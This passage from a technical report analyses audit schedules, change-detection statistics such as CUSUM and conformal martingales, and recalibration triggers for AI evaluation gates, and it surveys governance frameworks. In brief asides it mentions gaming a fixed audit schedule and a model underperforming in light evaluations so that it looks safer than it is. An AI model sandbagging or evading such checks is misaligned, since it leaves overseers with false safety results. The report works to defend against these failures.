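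| 5 cycles | 10 | 29 | 100 | 4 |
| 10 cycles | 20 | 59 | 200 | 9 |
| 20 cycles | 40 | 118 | 400 | 19 |
| 50 cycles | 100 | 294 | 1,000 | 49 |

The delay also varies widely around its average. With d = 0.17, the first audit reveals the shift 17% of the time, and about one time in twenty the team waits more than 160 cycles. TIMEGATE's 100-cycle simulation had nine audits after calibration. If a shift like this had come right after calibration, there is about a 19% chance that all nine would have shown agreement.

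With a fallback band, nine errors still go unnoticed for each one that audits find. When scores are around 0.82, a band of two points on each side leaves about 6% of decisions silently wrong, so audits take about 170 cycles on average to find one.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A disagreement doesn't prove that anything has shifted. In the running example, the two evaluations disagree on 1.7% of candidates before the shift. A team that raises an alarm at the first disagreement will get a false alarm about every 59 audits, or 590 cycles.

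The rolling recalibration that Chakraborty and colleagues propose is close to this rule. If the target is 98% and the team counts ten audits, one disagreement lowers the agreement rate to 90% and triggers the alarm. A single disagreement will trigger it unless the record contains at least 50 results, which would take 500 cycles to collect.

To get fewer false alarms, the team can wait for two disagreements within ten consecutive audits. The average wait for an alarm is

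(1/p) × (1 + 1/q), where q = 1 − (1 − p)⁹

Here p is the disagreement rate, and q is the chance that another disagreement follows within the next nine audits.

| Rule | Audits between false alarms | Audits to detect the shift | Silent disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disagreement | 59 | 6 | 9 |
| Two within ten audits | 470 | 13 | 20 |

False alarms become eight times rarer, but the delay more than doubles, to about 130 cycles. Which rule is better depends on how much work an alarm causes. If an alarm only requires the team to run both evaluations for a few more cycles, a false alarm every 590 cycles is probably tolerable.

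### CUSUM and Lorden's bound

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the classic rule for detecting a change in a stream of observations. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used it for quality control. After each observation x, the team updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of the observation before the shift and p₁(x) is its probability afterwards. Observations more likely after the shift raise the total S, and the others lower it, though never below zero. The team raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level h.

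In the running example, a disagreement adds ln(0.17/0.017), or 2.30, and an agreement subtracts 0.17. With h = 3.2, any two disagreements within ten audits trigger the alarm. Some patterns of three disagreements over a longer period also trigger it, but they are rare. This gives about 460 audits between false alarms and a delay of 13 audits, almost the same as the simpler rule.

A more sophisticated detection rule would hardly shorten the delay. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay for any given average time between false alarms. The result assumes independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. A team that wants to detect the shift sooner at the same false-alarm rate therefore needs more informative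 data.

The mathematician Gary Lorden derived a well-known lower bound on this delay in 1971. If false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average, the delay is at least about

ln γ / I

where I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observation after the shift provides. For yes-or-no results with disagreement rates p₀ before the shift and p₁ after it,

I = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

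With disagreement rates of 0.017 before the shift and 0.17 after it, I is about 0.25. For false alarms 460 audits apart, the formula gives a minimum delay of 24 audits, but CUSUM takes only 13. For an alarm at the first disagreement, the formula gives a minimum of 16 audits, but the true delay is 6.

Lorden's theorem holds only asymptotically. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that the formula describes what happens as γ grows without limit. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the two approximations behind it: the delay of CUSUM is about h/I, and the time between false alarms grows in proportion to eʰ. The first approximation works well here, giving a delay of 3.2/0.25, or about 13. But e³·² is only about 25, and the actual time between false alarms is almost 19 times as long. Lorden's formula leaves out this constant factor, which would matter less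 with millions of observations between false alarms, but a gate has only a few dozen audits.

The bound can also make detection look much easier than it is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies it to monitors that try to detect when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the bound on the delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap arose because the learned score captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. A standard correction for related observations also overshot about tenfold at such short delays.

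### Comparing scores and auditing random items

An audit produces two scores, but M records only whether they led to the same decision. Suppose an update to the judge in the partial evaluation adds three points to every partial score, while full scores stay around 0.90. The gate now promotes nearly three-quarters of the candidates it should hold, up from just over a third. The disagreement rate still falls from 1.7% to about 0.6%, because bad candidates are rare and the extra points prevent many wrong holds. The agreement record therefore improves while the gate becomes less safe, and the next disagreement takes about 160 audits to appear.

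The team can detect the problem much sooner from the gap between the scores. If it draws a new random sample of 200 items for each audit, the gap has a standard error of about two points when scores are around 0.90. Averaging the gap over four audits cuts the standard error to about one point, which makes a three-point bias clear.

When the candidates move towards the threshold, the team can notice without an audit. Partial scores that used to average 0.90 now average 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.048 for individual cycles, so three or four cycles are usually enough to see the drop. By the same divergence measure, one partial score provides about 1.4 units of evidence. An audited decision provides 0.25, or 0.025 per cycle when audits are ten cycles apart, so partial scores provide about 55 times as much evidence per cycle. Like the fallback rate, however, partial scores can't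 show whether the partial evaluation has become biased.

A team can look for bias in every cycle by spreading its auditing over time. Suppose an AI judge grades all 2,000 answers in the partial evaluation and experts grade them in the full one. Auditing with the full evaluation every ten cycles requires an average of 200 expert grades per cycle. The team could instead have experts grade 20 random answers in every cycle, which requires a tenth as many grades.

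Suppose the judge normally passes 5% of all answers when experts would fail them, and fails another 5% when experts would pass them. An update then raises the wrong passes to 15%, which makes every partial score ten points too high. After five cycles, the team has 100 expert grades, and the average gap between judge and experts is about three standard errors from zero. If full scores average 0.82, about 30% of gate decisions are wrong after the update, or one or two in those five cycles. If the team relies only on M and runs a full audit every ten cycles, the first disagreement takes about 33 cycles to appear, and M gives no signal in the first nine.

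Small random audits work best when the partial evaluation differs from the full one in its judge, its choice of items or its predictions. If the partial evaluation is already a new random sample graded with the full instrument, there is no bias to detect, and extra random items reduce wrong decisions only by making the sample larger.

### Fixed and random audit times

There seems to be no published comparison of fixed and random audit times for promotion gates, but the basic effects are easy to calculate. If a team audits each cycle with probability 1/N instead of auditing every Nth cycle, the chance of observing a disagreement in any given cycle is d/N. On average, the delay is therefore still N/d cycles, and N − 1 disagreements still go unnoticed.

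If shifts are equally likely at any time, the fixed schedule detects them a little sooner. A shift comes halfway between two audits on average, so with N=10 and d=0.17 the average delay is 54 cycles, compared with 59 for random audits. The fixed schedule also limits the gap between audits, while random audits have a 4% chance of leaving the next 30 cycles without one.

A fixed audit schedule can consistently miss errors that follow a pattern in the candidates. Suppose the team introduces a new base model in cycles 5, 15, 25 and so on, and the partial evaluation gets half of those decisions wrong. Audits in cycles 10, 20, 30 and so on will never reveal these errors, whereas random audits at the same rate would find the first one after about 200 cycles on average. Developers can also create such a pattern if they know which cycles will be audited, by holding back a doubtful candidate until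 the cycle after an audit.

A compromise is to audit one randomly chosen cycle in each block of ten. This leaves at most 18 cycles between audits, and the audits follow no regular pattern. The team should reveal the choice only after finalizing the candidate. Even so, if the first nine cycles in a block pass without an audit, everyone knows that the tenth will have one.

*Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) studies detection when measurements travel over an unreliable connection to the person or system that must raise the alarm. For yes-or-no measurements, it derives a delay bound of the same form as Lorden's. Lost measurements resemble skipped audits, except that a team chooses which audits to skip.

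The right audit period depends on how often shifts occur and how much harm an error does. Suppose shifts come S cycles apart on average, and one silent wrong decision costs as much as w full evaluations. Over S cycles, the team pays for S/N audits and suffers N − 1 silent errors from the shift. The total cost is lowest at

N = √(S / w)

If each error counts as much as ten full evaluations, the best period is ten cycles when a shift occurs every 1,000 cycles and about three when one occurs every 100. The size of the shift doesn't affect the best period because d cancels out. The formula leaves out false alarms and errors that occur without a shift, and it assumes that the team detects each shift well before the next one.

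### Monitors with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The rules so far control the average time between false alarms, so a team that runs such a rule for long enough will eventually get a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead gives a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test also ignores benign shifts, those that raise the model's error rate by no more than a chosen tolerance.

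Before deployment, the team calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate from labelled examples. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, using a method that stays valid however often the team checks. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

One experiment distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at ten percentage points. The only distortion that consistently harmed the model was moving the digits within the image, although this was arguably the mildest to the human eye. A test for any change could have raised alarms over harmless distortions.

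A team could apply this test to a gate by treating each disagreement in an audit as an error. But if the calibration phase lasted only ten cycles and all ten agreed, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would be 26%, and the test would almost never raise an alarm about a rise to 17%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which avoids this problem. With a limit of 5% and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the test would need at least 31 audits on average to detect a disagreement rate of 17%, even with the best possible bets. With N=10, that is 310 cycles.

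*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) covers the same kind of harmful shift and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the shift raises the model's loss more.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to reduce the number of true labels a monitor needs. At each step, the monitor uses one true label and 15 labels predicted by another model, which resembles auditing a few random items in every cycle. In a test on images with increasing noise, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm.

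In a test on a language model that answers questions, harder questions began at step 200 and the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one with only true labels at about step 530. Alarms came earlier with better predictions, at step 450 on average with labels from GPT-4.1 and step 509 with those from a small open model. The total allowance for false alarms was 25%, so a monitor with a lower allowance would have been even slower.

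The delay arises partly because, when conditions can keep changing, these monitors track the average error rate since monitoring began. A long record with few errors keeps that average low even after errors become more frequent. Suppose a gate has had 100 audits with a disagreement rate of 1.7% before the rate rises to 17%. The overall average passes 5% only after another 28 audits, even before any allowance for uncertainty. After 300 audits at the lower rate, it takes 83 more.

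### Conformal test martingales and their successors

A conformal test martingale can be used to detect any change in a stream of data. Each new observation gets a score, which the monitor ranks among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets against the ranks being equally likely and raises an alarm when its capital reaches 1/α. This gives the same guarantee as the e-processes used for early stopping.

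In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these monitors responded to slow drift in much the same way whether it was harmful or harmless. They also note that the monitors' evidence can fade after a shift, because the new data join the comparison group and soon look normal.

Newer methods address some of these problems. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted ranks so that the monitor can adapt to some changes in the data. Other methods compare every new score with a fixed reference sample, so shifted data can't enter the comparison group. But the sample is only an estimate of normal conditions, so the monitor has to allow for its error.

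One such method reduces the winnings from each bet to cover that error. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) found that this method detects late shifts slowly. In a simulation, its median delay was 24 rounds for an immediate shift but 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal rounds. The monitor loses money on its bets before the shift and has to win it back afterward.

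Their solution divides the starting capital among many bettors, one starting in each round, so the bettor that starts just after the shift has lost nothing in earlier rounds. When images became corrupted after 8,000 normal ones, this cut the median delay from 245 rounds to 51. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor can avoid this if it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM's worst-case delay doesn't grow this way, because CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur.

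*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids the deduction by calculating the exact probability of each rank. With n reference scores, the tth new score has rank j with probability (1 + the number of earlier new scores with rank j) / (n + t). Kuang and Xia's monitor detected shifts sooner than the method with the deduction in every simulated setting taken from earlier work. They also prove that a reference sample of fixed size limits the power of every monitor that makes no assumptions about the form of the data.

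This limit matters for a gate with a short calibration phase. In the running example, partial scores drop from around 0.90 to around 0.82, which moves their average rank from the middle of the reference scores to about the 12th percentile, a change of 0.38. With ten reference scores and a 95% confidence band, the older method deducts 0.43 for estimation error. Because the deduction is larger than the change, no constant bet could be expected to profit from this drop, however long the team waited. With 100 reference scores, the deduction would be 0.14.

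*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) speeds up detection by lowering the alarm level. The usual level of 1/α must work for every e-process, so it is often higher than necessary for a particular monitor. The method runs the monitor on data without a shift and records its highest capital in each run. Limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 19 such runs, each as long as the planned monitoring period. A team is unlikely to have 19 histories of 100 cycles without a shift, but it can simulate them for rank-based monitors because the probability of each rank is known.

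### What monitors without labels miss

For a promotion gate, the labels are results from the full evaluation. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the prediction-powered monitor, and a CUSUM based on M all need some of these labels. The monitors by Liu and colleagues and by Kuang and Xia can use partial scores alone, which the team has in every cycle.

A monitor that detects only higher or lower scores can miss a change in their spread. Suppose full scores still average 0.90 but their standard deviation doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. More candidates are then close to the threshold, and the disagreement rate rises from 1.7% to about 5%. The monitor can miss this because high and low ranks cancel out, which keeps the average rank in the middle. Kuang and Xia therefore offer a second monitor that measures how far scores are from the middle, and a combination of the two. The combination detected changes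 in spread that the older method had almost no power to detect.

Monitors that don't use labels can also raise alarms over shifts that increase agreement. If better training raises the candidates' scores from around 0.90 to around 0.95, the distribution has clearly shifted, but the two evaluations agree even more often than before.

With labels, a monitor can separate different kinds of change. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) splits the evidence into two parts, one for changes in how common each label is and one for changes in the data that go with each label. Labels don't guarantee fast detection, though. The monitor that Priye and colleagues tested detected the mildest shift only 11.3% of the time.

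The most serious problem is a change in the relationship between partial and full scores. For example, if harder items enter only the full test, the partial scores don't change. Two shifts can also cancel out. Suppose full scores drop from about 0.90 to 0.82 just as an update makes the AI judge eight points more lenient. Partial scores still average 0.90 with the same spread, so no monitor of those scores can detect the change, yet about 29% of gate decisions are wrong. Expert grades for 20 random answers per cycle would reveal the gap in about seven cycles.

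## When and how to recalibrate

Audits can take dozens of cycles to reveal a shift, and monitors of partial scores can miss one entirely. A team therefore needs to decide in advance what will make it run both evaluations again. The trigger can be a known event, such as a new model family, judge or set of test items. It can also be a date, or a statistic such as the agreement rate in recent audits.

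### Events, dates and statistics

A known event lets the team recalibrate before any decision goes wrong. If the team replaces the judge in its partial evaluation, it can start running both evaluations the same day. By contrast, an audit every ten cycles takes about 59 cycles to reveal a shift that causes disagreement on 17% of candidates. But event triggers only work if somebody knows about the event. A supplier can update the model behind an AI judge without announcing it, and user traffic can drift without any event.

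In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) recommend that certain events trigger an audit of gates that compare customer-service agents. In such a gate, one language model plays the customer, another (the judge) grades the conversation, and the agent with the higher score is promoted. The audit is more expensive and checks whether the agent completed the task, mostly by inspecting the resulting database. Bodhwani and colleagues advise teams to run the gate on every change, but to run the audit only when the judge or simulated customer changes, the pool of candidates shifts, or candidates are nearly equal.

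Their experiments support these triggers. Across 25 configurations of 14 models, the gate and the audit ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the gate chose the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for agents further apart. The 31% is uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 50%. Among the better half of the agents, 55% of pairs were this close. The trigger for nearly equal candidates would therefore require an audit in most of those comparisons, which makes it more a rule for falling back to the audit when candidates are close than a schedule for recalibrating the gate.

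The results also show why a new judge should trigger recalibration even if it ranks agents much as the old one did. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but GPT-5.5's grades were about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. A gate with a fixed threshold would therefore become stricter after a switch from Opus to GPT-5.5. The gap between the two judges was also 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others, so a new family of candidates can change the judge's errors too. The experiments show where the gate fails, but they used one fixed set of agents, so they don't test whether the proposed triggers would catch a later change in time.

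A statistic can detect unannounced changes, but only the kinds it responds to. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several statistics on small language models that choose among fixed options, for example to route a support ticket. Each test stream had 200 normal inputs followed by 200 from a shifted source. A measure of how unusual the inputs looked detected 97% to 98% of moves to a new subject area, after about 12 inputs on average, but almost no changes in how common each correct answer was. A count of the answers the model chose detected 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 inputs. The count's false-alarm rate was 6% for one model and 10% for the other, above the intended 5%.

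A gate could use such statistics to detect new kinds of test item, since a partial evaluation of 200 items supplies enough data in a single cycle. A change in the candidates is harder to detect, because each cycle adds only one candidate.

Bodhwani and colleagues advise against recalibrating on a fixed schedule. That makes sense for changes the team makes itself, but scheduled recalibration also protects against changes that no event or statistic reveals. Suppose the team runs both the partial and full evaluations for ten cycles in every hundred. If the disagreement rate has risen to 17%, there is an 84% chance of at least one disagreement in those ten cycles. With a 10% slice, audits every ten cycles and a 5% fallback rate, each ten-cycle phase adds the equivalent of about 8.5 full evaluations, whether or not anything has changed. It is reasonable to recalibrate after every known event,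 use audits to look for unknown ones, and schedule recalibration as a backstop.

### The trailing-agreement rule

TIMEGATE's rolling recalibration returns a team to running both partial and full evaluation when recent agreement between the two falls below a target. Chakraborty and colleagues plan to test it on benchmarks with controlled shifts over at least 500 cycles.

With a 98% target, a single disagreement triggers recalibration unless the window holds at least 50 audits, so windows of 10, 20 and 49 audits all work the same way. A partial evaluation whose true agreement rate is exactly 98% meets the target, but with audits every ten cycles it would still trigger recalibration about once every 500 cycles.

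A window of 50 audits allows one disagreement, but it doubles the average delay from 59 cycles to about 118 for a shift with 17% disagreement.

The team should also keep results from the fallback band out of the window. The full evaluation runs on every candidate in the band, so those cycles produce values of M too, but it has already decided those candidates correctly. In the running example with scores around 0.90, the two evaluations disagree on about 29% of candidates within two points of the threshold, compared with 1.7% of all candidates. If the team counted these results, the rule would trigger within 100 cycles about 70% of the time even if nothing had changed.

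Chakraborty and colleagues do not say when the team may go back to partial evaluation. If the team uses the same rule with a window of ten results, it needs ten agreements in a row. Even if the true agreement rate is only 83%, the team will get ten in a row after about 32 cycles on average, provided it runs both evaluations every cycle. It would then return to a partial evaluation that is wrong on one candidate in six.

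### Which old results still count

Once a trigger fires, the team should run both evaluations on every new candidate and act on the full result. This prevents further undetected errors while the team investigates. The team also has to decide which earlier results it can still use.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to decide when to recalibrate, describing each evaluation by five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. After a model update, the claims that depend on whatever changed need to be reassessed. Task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures can often stay in use, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially.

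In an invented example, a law firm uses an AI system to draft research memos. Lawyers review the memos it produces for 200 test requests about termination clauses and find one defective. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the firm's limit of 3%, so the test supports using the system for such requests. If the supplier then updates the model, the claim that the defect rate is below the limit becomes unresolved, though not necessarily false. The firm can keep its rules for choosing requests and scoring memos, but it has to generate and review new memos.

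Every candidate at a promotion gate is a new model, so earlier outputs never directly show how the current one will score. An agreement rate can still carry over as a claim about a population of candidates. The team has to define that population in advance, for example as small updates to one base model with one training method. Applied to a gate, Reynolds's rule suggests the following:

| What changed | Results that no longer count | What the team can keep |
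|---|---|---|
| Base model or training method | Agreement rate and fitted predictors | Items, answer key and scoring rules |
| Judge in the partial evaluation | Partial scores and agreement rate | Full scores and stored answers |
| Items in the full test | Full decisions and agreement rate | Results on the remaining items |
| Harness for both evaluations | All scores and the agreement rate | Items, answer key and scoring rules |

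Stored answers can make recalibration much faster after a change of judge. If the team has kept the answers of 50 recent candidates, the new judge can regrade them, and the team can compare the resulting decisions with the old full ones. This gives 50 values of M without rerunning any candidate, as long as the candidates haven't changed. If the team replaces 500 of the 2,000 test items, it can run old candidates on only the 500 new ones and combine the results with those on the other 1,500. Neither shortcut works if the team kept only total scores, and Reynolds asks evaluators to preserve item-level results for similar reasons.

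Some suppliers don't let customers freeze a version or find out what changed. Reynolds concludes that in such cases the evidence supports only a narrower or conditional use. For a hosted judge, a team can regrade the same stored answers in every cycle. A few grades may vary by chance, but a sudden change in many of them reveals an unannounced update.

### Decisions since the last clean audit

If an audit finds a disagreement, earlier decisions based on partial evaluation are in doubt too. The team should first run the full evaluation on the model now in use, because a wrongly promoted model can harm users for as long as it stays in use. If it fails, the team can restore the latest version that passed a full evaluation.

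Next, the team can recheck every candidate since the last audit in which the two evaluations agreed. With audits every ten cycles, that is nine candidates. Each has already answered 200 of the 2,000 items, so running the other 1,800 takes 0.9 of a full evaluation, or about eight full evaluations for all nine. The team should recheck holds as well as promotions, so that its new record covers both kinds of error.

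With a disagreement rate of 17%, the first audit after a shift is clean 83% of the time, so the shift has usually begun before the last clean audit. To reach back to its start about 95% of the time, the team would have to recheck 16 audit periods, which means 144 candidates and about 130 full evaluations. A log of changes can save the team most of this work. If it shows that the judge changed 23 cycles ago, the team can start there.

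The team already has the partial score, so each recheck also produces a new value of M. Results from after the shift can then count towards the next calibration.

### Meeting the standard again

A new calibration has to meet the same standard as the old one, which for a 98% agreement rate means 149 agreements and no disagreements. Repeated recalibration requires a stricter standard, because each attempt gives a poor partial evaluation another chance to pass by luck. To limit that risk to 5% over five recalibrations, the team can allow 1% for each, which raises the requirement to 228 agreements with no disagreements.

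Correcting the partial evaluation may not be an adequate substitute for collecting new evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues gave different weights to different types of simulated customer, which raised the correlation with true success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the weights. On customer types they had left out, the correlation was 0.68, worse than with no correction. Averaging four judges didn't help with close pairs either, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The only remedy that worked was to give no verdict when the difference between two scores was within the noise, which cut the error rate on the remaining close pairs to 14.8%.

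The reference for recalibration also has to measure the right thing. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 conversations. Two AI judges' scores correlated with their satisfaction ratings at 0.83 and 0.85. Yet the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the people rated as satisfactory, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample. A team that recalibrated its judge against satisfaction would see good agreement but learn nothing about whether customers got what they needed.

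SHIFT-JEV shows how small test sets can undermine a new certificate. The system answers only when its estimated risk of error is below a cut-off, and it chooses the cut-off with an exact binomial bound at 90% confidence. It tries the strictest cut-off first and stops at the first failure. With 400 labelled examples and an error limit of 5%, the main version failed to certify any cut-off in five of six runs, so it answered nothing. In one of those runs, looser cut-offs would have passed, but the procedure stopped before testing them. The strictest cut-off keeps the fewest examples, and with 60 examples a single error puts the bound above 5%.

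With an error limit of 10%, the system could answer. But the certificate doesn't cover shifted data, and on that data the error rate exceeded the limit in four of 27 tests for the smaller language model and six of 27 for the larger one. In a later analysis, Saeed and colleagues had the system use the stricter of two cut-offs, one certified on normal data and one on deliberately shifted data. This reduced the violations to three for the smaller model and two for the larger one. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

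SHIFT-JEV also retrains the model when labelled data from a new source arrive. Its gate keeps the update only if the new version does significantly better on 80 new examples and loses no more than five points on old data. For the smaller model, the gate accepted every update for new kinds of data and rejected every update in a control stage without a shift. For the larger model, it rejected the financial news updates in all three runs because their gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to be significant on 80 examples. The model ended with 65.9% accuracy on that task, while methods that always updated reached 68.7% to 73.0%.

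After retraining, the researchers certified new cut-offs using 160 examples for each source and a 10% limit on the error rate. This worked for customer requests that included some outside the listed options: the smaller model answered 44.5% of all these requests and got 4.5% of its answers wrong. On the original tasks, its error rate was 11.6%, above the limit. On financial news, it answered only 1.2% of inputs and got 40% of those wrong, but that was only two errors in about five answers. It answered no banking requests. Saeed and colleagues recommend larger test sets for both the update gate and the new certificates. A promotion gate has even less data, since collecting 160 results on agreement would take 160 cycles.

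### The break-even point

Shifts limit how long a calibration stays useful, so a team has to recover its cost before the next one. Suppose shifts come S cycles apart and the team calibrates for K cycles after each. If one full evaluation costs one unit, a calibration cycle costs 1 + α, where α is the share of items in the partial evaluation. Every other cycle costs

c = α + 1/N + f

where N is the number of cycles between audits and f is the share of candidates that need the fallback. The saving compared with running the full evaluation every time is

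saving = 1 − c − (1 + α − c) × K/S

With 10% slices, audits every ten cycles and 5% fallbacks, c is 0.25. If a shift comes every 200 cycles, ten calibration cycles use 11 units and the other 190 use 47.5. The total is 58.5 units instead of 200, a saving of about 71%. With 149 calibration cycles, the total is about 177 units and the saving is 12%.

| Calibration cycles | Agreement rate shown if all agree | Saving, shift every 200 cycles | Saving, shift every 1,000 cycles | Shifts must be at least this far apart |
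|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 74% | 71% | 74% | 12 cycles |
| 59 | above 95% | 50% | 70% | 67 cycles |
| 149 | above 98% | 12% | 62% | 169 cycles |
| 299 | above 99% | none | 50% | 339 cycles |

A team whose conditions change every 200 cycles can therefore have a large saving or strong evidence of agreement, but not both.

These figures assume that the team learns of each shift immediately. If it relies on audits and needs 59 cycles to detect a shift, a 149-cycle calibration ends 208 cycles after the shift. By then the next shift has happened, so the team never has a current agreement rate.

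The saving also falls if the shift brings candidates closer to the threshold. When scores drop from around 0.90 to around 0.82, a two-point band sends about 30% of candidates to the full evaluation. At that fallback rate, the saving is 47% with ten calibration cycles and 5% with 149. Chakraborty and colleagues also point out that such savings apply only to the evaluation stage. If evaluation uses 30% of a cycle's resources, a 71% saving reduces the total by 21%, and a 12% saving by less than 4%.

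By comparison, a new random sample of 200 items with a fallback band set for a 1% risk also saves 71% when scores average 0.90, and 22% when they average 0.82, and it needs no calibration phase. Calibrating for agreement makes more sense when the partial evaluation costs far less and is not a random sample, such as when it uses a cheaper judge.

### Triggers in official codes and company frameworks

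Developers of the most capable AI models also combine light and full evaluations, though usually to look for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers this in its safety and security chapter. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the chapter's drafting describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act.

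According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" and complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for company frameworks in which developers define trigger points for both kinds of evaluation throughout development and deployment. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must fix their criteria for acceptable risk in advance so they can't loosen them just before a release.

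Releasing a new model triggers a full assessment even if every light evaluation has gone well. This is safer than TIMEGATE's partial-only phase, in which a good partial score is usually enough for promotion. But a misleading light evaluation can still delay finding a problem during development.

The Code's closest equivalent to a standard for replacing a full evaluation is a general principle in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Under this principle, developers will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Like a certificate from a random sample, this exception depends on how clear the current result is, so past agreement between light and full evaluations would not be enough by itself.

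The Code also requires model evaluations to bring out a model's full abilities, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains. Developers can do this by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. A model that performs below its abilities in a light evaluation will look safer than it is. None of these provisions requires a developer to show that its light evaluation predicts the full one.

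Company frameworks also use events and statistics as triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for scalable evaluations before deployment. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a follow-up capability assessment when the company moved a model to stronger safeguards. It also allowed deployment under the weaker standard if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. This rule resembles a gate that sends only borderline candidates to further testing.

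Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) doesn't list in detail the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify them in advance, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. Without a fixed full evaluation, a developer can't calculate how often a lighter one agrees with it. Anthropic does use a statistic for one threshold, which it considers crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

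The policy also suggests that one risk analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for every release. As with an agreement rate, the value of that analysis for a new model depends on how the developer defines the category and whether the model belongs to it.
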